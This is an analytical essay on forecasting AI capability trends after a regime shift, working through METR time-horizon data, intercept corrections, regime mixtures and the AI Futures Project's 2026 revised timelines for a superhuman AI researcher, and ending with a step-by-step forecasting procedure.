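Changing the weights barely matters here because both trends start from 5 hours and the surprise was in the level. The usual remedy is an intercept correction, which Clements and Hendry (1996) analysed in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*. The forecaster measures how far the latest observation lies from the trend line and adds that gap to every later forecast, so the line keeps its slope but restarts from the newest point.

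| Doubling time | Forecast from 5 hours in November | Forecast from 12 hours in February |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 hours | 35 hours |
| 4 months | 49 hours | 78 hours |
| 105 days, the pace during 2025 | 71 hours | 105 hours |

Even the slow trend, restarted, gives 35 hours for the end of the year, well above Cotra's January median.

An intercept correction works well after a level shift. But if the gap between the forecast and the latest result is noise, the forecaster carries that noise into every later forecast at full size. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, before it fixed a bug in its modelling. Restarting the four-month trend from that estimate gives 94 hours, compared with 78 from the corrected one, so the bug would have raised the forecast by 16 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein describing the February measurement as "extremely noisy."

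A better rule keeps only part of the gap:

share to keep = (typical real jump)² ÷ ((typical real jump)² + (typical measurement error)²)

If real jumps are typically half a doubling and measurement errors are typically a whole doubling, the share is 20%. The four-month trend then restarts from 8.3 hours and reaches 54 hours by the end of the year.

An error in the level matters less if it affects every model alike. For example, counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, according to ErnestScribbler, but that doesn't affect a forecast of METR's own figure as long as METR keeps its method. However, the possible error by a factor of 2.3 mentioned earlier would shift a forecast of what AI can really do by almost five months if horizons double every four months.

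### What judgment added

After the February measurement, Cotra guessed that AI agents would have a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of 2026. Restarting the trend from 12 hours at the pace of 2025 gives the same number, but deciding to trust both inputs took judgment.

Cotra had reasons beyond the headline estimate. METR estimated that 19 of its tasks would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four on every attempt. AI agents had also written a browser and a C compiler, precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. This evidence, which a line fitted to time horizons can't reflect, suggests that the February score wasn't just luck.

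Another argument was that very long projects usually split into parts that different people can do. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks and coordinate, they may be able to make progress on projects of almost any length, and their time horizon would then grow faster than exponentially. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. Only judgment can supply this kind of consideration, and it could justify putting a small probability on a much faster regime.

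By November, Cotra's January median looked too low and the revised guess too high. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on 20 November, and according to Faisal, it found that the best models could finish tasks that take about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the four-month trend from the original 5 hours was almost exactly right, since it gives 39 hours for that date, while the restarted trend gives 62. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 52 hours by the end of the year, roughly one doubling above the January median and one below the revised guess.

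On this evidence, the best forecast in February would have used the faster slope and mostly ignored the new level. But Cotra's revised guess was about less open-ended tasks than METR's November ones, and agents may well have passed 100 hours on the tasks she had in mind.

In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. In March, after more than quadrupling the horizon forecast, Cotra still thought 10% was about right, so the horizon trend evidently had little weight in that judgment.

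### Probabilities for each regime

Averaging logarithms gives a single number, which hides the possibility that one trend is right and the other wrong. A mixture over regimes keeps the two trends separate. The forecaster gives each regime a probability, forecasts the outcome within each, and combines the distributions in a linear pool.

Suppose the slow trend has a probability of 73% and the fast one 27%, and that each trend's forecast is typically wrong by half a doubling. The mixture has a 20th percentile of 15 hours, a median of 22 and an 80th percentile of 41. Cotra's January figures were 15, 24 and 40, very close to this mixture, whether or not Cotra reasoned this way. The forecast's range was wide enough for someone who gave the fast trend about a one-in-four chance, so the problem was that low probability.

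*METR Time Horizons* sets out three paths for the time horizon: doubling every seven months, doubling every 3.5 months, and doubling every 3.5 months before returning to seven. If the return comes at the end of 2026, the last two paths both rise from 5 hours to 68 by that point. A year later, the lasting acceleration reaches 735 hours and the temporary one 224, while the slow path reaches 61. On these assumptions, measurements from 2026 can't distinguish the two accelerations, so the forecaster has to rely on arguments about the cause, such as whether companies can keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning. Experts are much more useful for assessing those arguments than for estimating the horizon directly, which they may do by reading the chart.

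Sometimes a single fact settles which regime applies. The psychologist Paul Meehl described such a case in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody should stick to the formula, because its data contain no such cases and the new fact is certain and decisive.

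A government order to halt large training runs would be a broken-leg case, a fact that justifies overriding the compute trend. The February time horizon wasn't, because it was one more noisy observation of a kind the formula already uses. METR's assessment of Anthropic falls between the two, because it contains information that the public trend lacks but leaves the size of the effect uncertain. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that experts who may override a formula tend to find too many exceptions. A forecaster who overrides the trend should therefore be able to name the fact that justifies doing so and explain why the data could not have included it.

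### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project faced this choice with its own model in November 2026. In August, Lifland and colleagues had felt "somewhat more confident" after improving it. METR's assessment of Anthropic then implied that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7 (a doubling of the old pace, divided by the 1.2-fold increase expected without AI's help). Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a multiple that high.

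Lifland and colleagues then forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, meaning roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance before 2029. The November forecasts moved the date to 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development.

They forecast dates in two ways. First, they kept the failed model, which produces many possible histories from different parameter values, and used only the histories that matched the estimated acceleration. Second, they tried simpler methods, most of which extend one recent series.

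| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model | February 2027 |
| Research taste, linear extrapolation | July or September 2027 |
| Gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas to pursue. In the typical surviving run of the filtered model, AI already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026. The filtered model also lets further automation increase the pace, which is why its date comes first. The dates are later if the filter also requires that AI was multiplying the pace by only 1.2 in May, because the surviving runs then grow more slowly.

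#### Relying on the tail

Filtering updates a forecast correctly if the model's structure is right and only its parameters were uncertain. But a result with a chance below 4% is also a reason to doubt the structure. Suppose a forecaster had been 80% confident in the structure, and thought that a multiple of 1.7 had a 4% chance if the structure was right and a 30% chance if it was missing something. After METR's report, confidence in the structure should fall to 35%. The filtered date would then deserve about a third of the weight, although the filter's output would not show this.

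Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations of the model's failure but couldn't reach strong conclusions. Without an explanation, nobody can tell whether a surviving run reproduces the fast progress in November because its parameters describe reality or because an extreme parameter makes up for something the model leaves out. The two cases would lead to quite different forecasts for 2027.

Filtering on 1.7 also treats METR's uncertain estimate as exact. Suppose the model's median for AI's contribution had been 1.2, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and METR's estimate is typically off by about 25%. Combining the two gives about 1.4. A forecaster who still trusts the model should use a figure close to that, because filtering on 1.7 relies on the model for what follows an acceleration while ignoring the probability the model gave to that acceleration. A forecaster who no longer trusts the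 model shouldn't use its tail to predict the next milestone.

For that reason, the simple extrapolations deserve more weight than the filtered model, at least until somebody finds out what went wrong. But the extrapolations aren't independent, because several use data from Anthropic and the research-taste method is a simplified version of the filtered model. Their agreement on 2027 or the first half of 2028 is therefore weaker evidence than the number of methods suggests. Lifland and colleagues published all the results side by side, so readers can choose their own weights, whereas 538 simply replaced its model in 2024.

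Under the filtered model, there is about a 50% chance that no superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of February 2027, while a forecaster expecting one in mid-2028 might put that chance at 90%. If none exists by then, the odds should shift by a factor of 1.8 towards the later forecast.

#### Relying on one redacted report

Most of this revision depends on METR's report. METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check it. METR also says that its own researchers and Anthropic's are significantly uncertain about the redacted evidence.

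Outsiders can still check whether the claim fits other facts. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster AI would have to make researchers to double the pace of AI progress. If better software had supplied half of earlier progress and training compute the rest, software would have to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if that matters as much as labour, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimated that researchers would have to be four to nine times as fast, then raised the figure to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

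Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such numbers implausible. Under the same kind of model, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to keep frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

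Tadepalli suggests another cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, one model implies progress would be 1.24 times as fast.

These alternatives explain a small acceleration well, but not a large one. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.11 gives about 1.4, the same as METR's estimate when it included models from all developers. If progress at Anthropic has really doubled, the alternatives leave a factor of about 1.45 unexplained. The disagreement therefore depends on the size of the acceleration, and the strongest evidence about that is redacted. Google's return to the frontier with its Gemini 4 models makes Tadepalli doubt even more that AI assistance now decides who leads.

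A forecaster can show how much a forecast depends on the report by forecasting with and without it. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 65% if METR's estimate is about right and 15% if it is much too high. Someone who thinks the estimate has a 60% chance of being about right should forecast 45%, and each additional ten points of confidence in it raises the forecast by five points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also puts the chance somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting, but thinks many were only making changes they should have made months earlier.

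The report contains even less evidence about the next step. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR studied progress in AI research and found nothing about whether automating that research would soon lead to such a system. People who expect a long delay between the two, perhaps because AI would need data from other fields, have no reason to change their minds. Evidence of a regime shift should change the weights only for forecasts that depend on the process that shifted.

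### A procedure

1. Identify the type of shift.
2. Ask experts for the probability of each regime, together with their reasons, and take the forecast within each regime from a trend.
3. Set the weights separately for each forecast distance.
4. Widen the range to cover uncertainty about both the regime and the current level.
5. Write down in advance what would reverse the change.

Suppose a forecaster applies this to METR's 50% time horizon, starting from about 40 hours on 20 November 2026. The type of shift depends on what they are forecasting. Naam finds much slower growth in OpenAI's internal data than on the benchmark charts. A forecast of METR's next figures can therefore use the fast trend, while a forecast of useful work inside companies needs its own starting level and possibly its own slope. If the change looks like a one-time jump, the forecaster should move the trend line to the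 new level but keep its slope and the old weights.

A panel might then give the probabilities below. The last row averages the logarithms of the forecasts.

| Regime | Probability | 20 February 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to doubling every 7 months | 30% | 54 hours | 150 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months continues | 50% | 72 hours | 520 hours |
| Further acceleration, to every 2.5 months | 20% | 92 hours | 1,600 hours |
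| Combined | | 69 hours | 450 hours |

Asking experts about regimes reduces double counting, since the trend enters only once, in the forecast columns. An expert who gives the middle regime 50% only because the chart looks straight still adds no information beyond the trend, so the organisers should ask for reasons as well.

Experts' opinions about the regime matter little three months ahead. If the panel moved 20 percentage points of probability from the middle regime to the slow one, the combined forecast would fall from 69 hours to 65 for February and from 450 to 350 for the end of the year. For short-range forecasts, the forecaster should rely on the refitted trend and put any spare effort into measuring the current level. For longer-range forecasts, the experts' probabilities deserve more attention, provided that their reasons concern the cause of the shift. If they have no such reasons,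 equal probabilities for the regimes are a reasonable start.

The range has to cover uncertainty about the regime as well as the spread around one trend line. If the current level is uncertain by one doubling, an 80% interval that also allows for the three regimes runs from roughly 30 to 170 hours in February and from roughly 110 to 1,800 hours at the end of the year. The interval should be somewhat wider than this, since the true regime may not be one of these three.

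The reversal rule needs the same arithmetic. The seven-month path reaches 82 hours at the end of June 2027. If METR reports that figure and its measurement is typically off by a doubling, the probability of the slow regime rises only from 30% to 47%. If the measurement is typically off by half a doubling, the probability rises to 81%. The forecaster could decide now to make the slow regime the main forecast after one precise reading near that path, or after several imprecise ones from different models, and to apply the same standard to readings near the fastest path. If METR changes its tasks again, a new figure shouldn't count towards a reversal in either direction until METR has run the same models on the old and new tasks.
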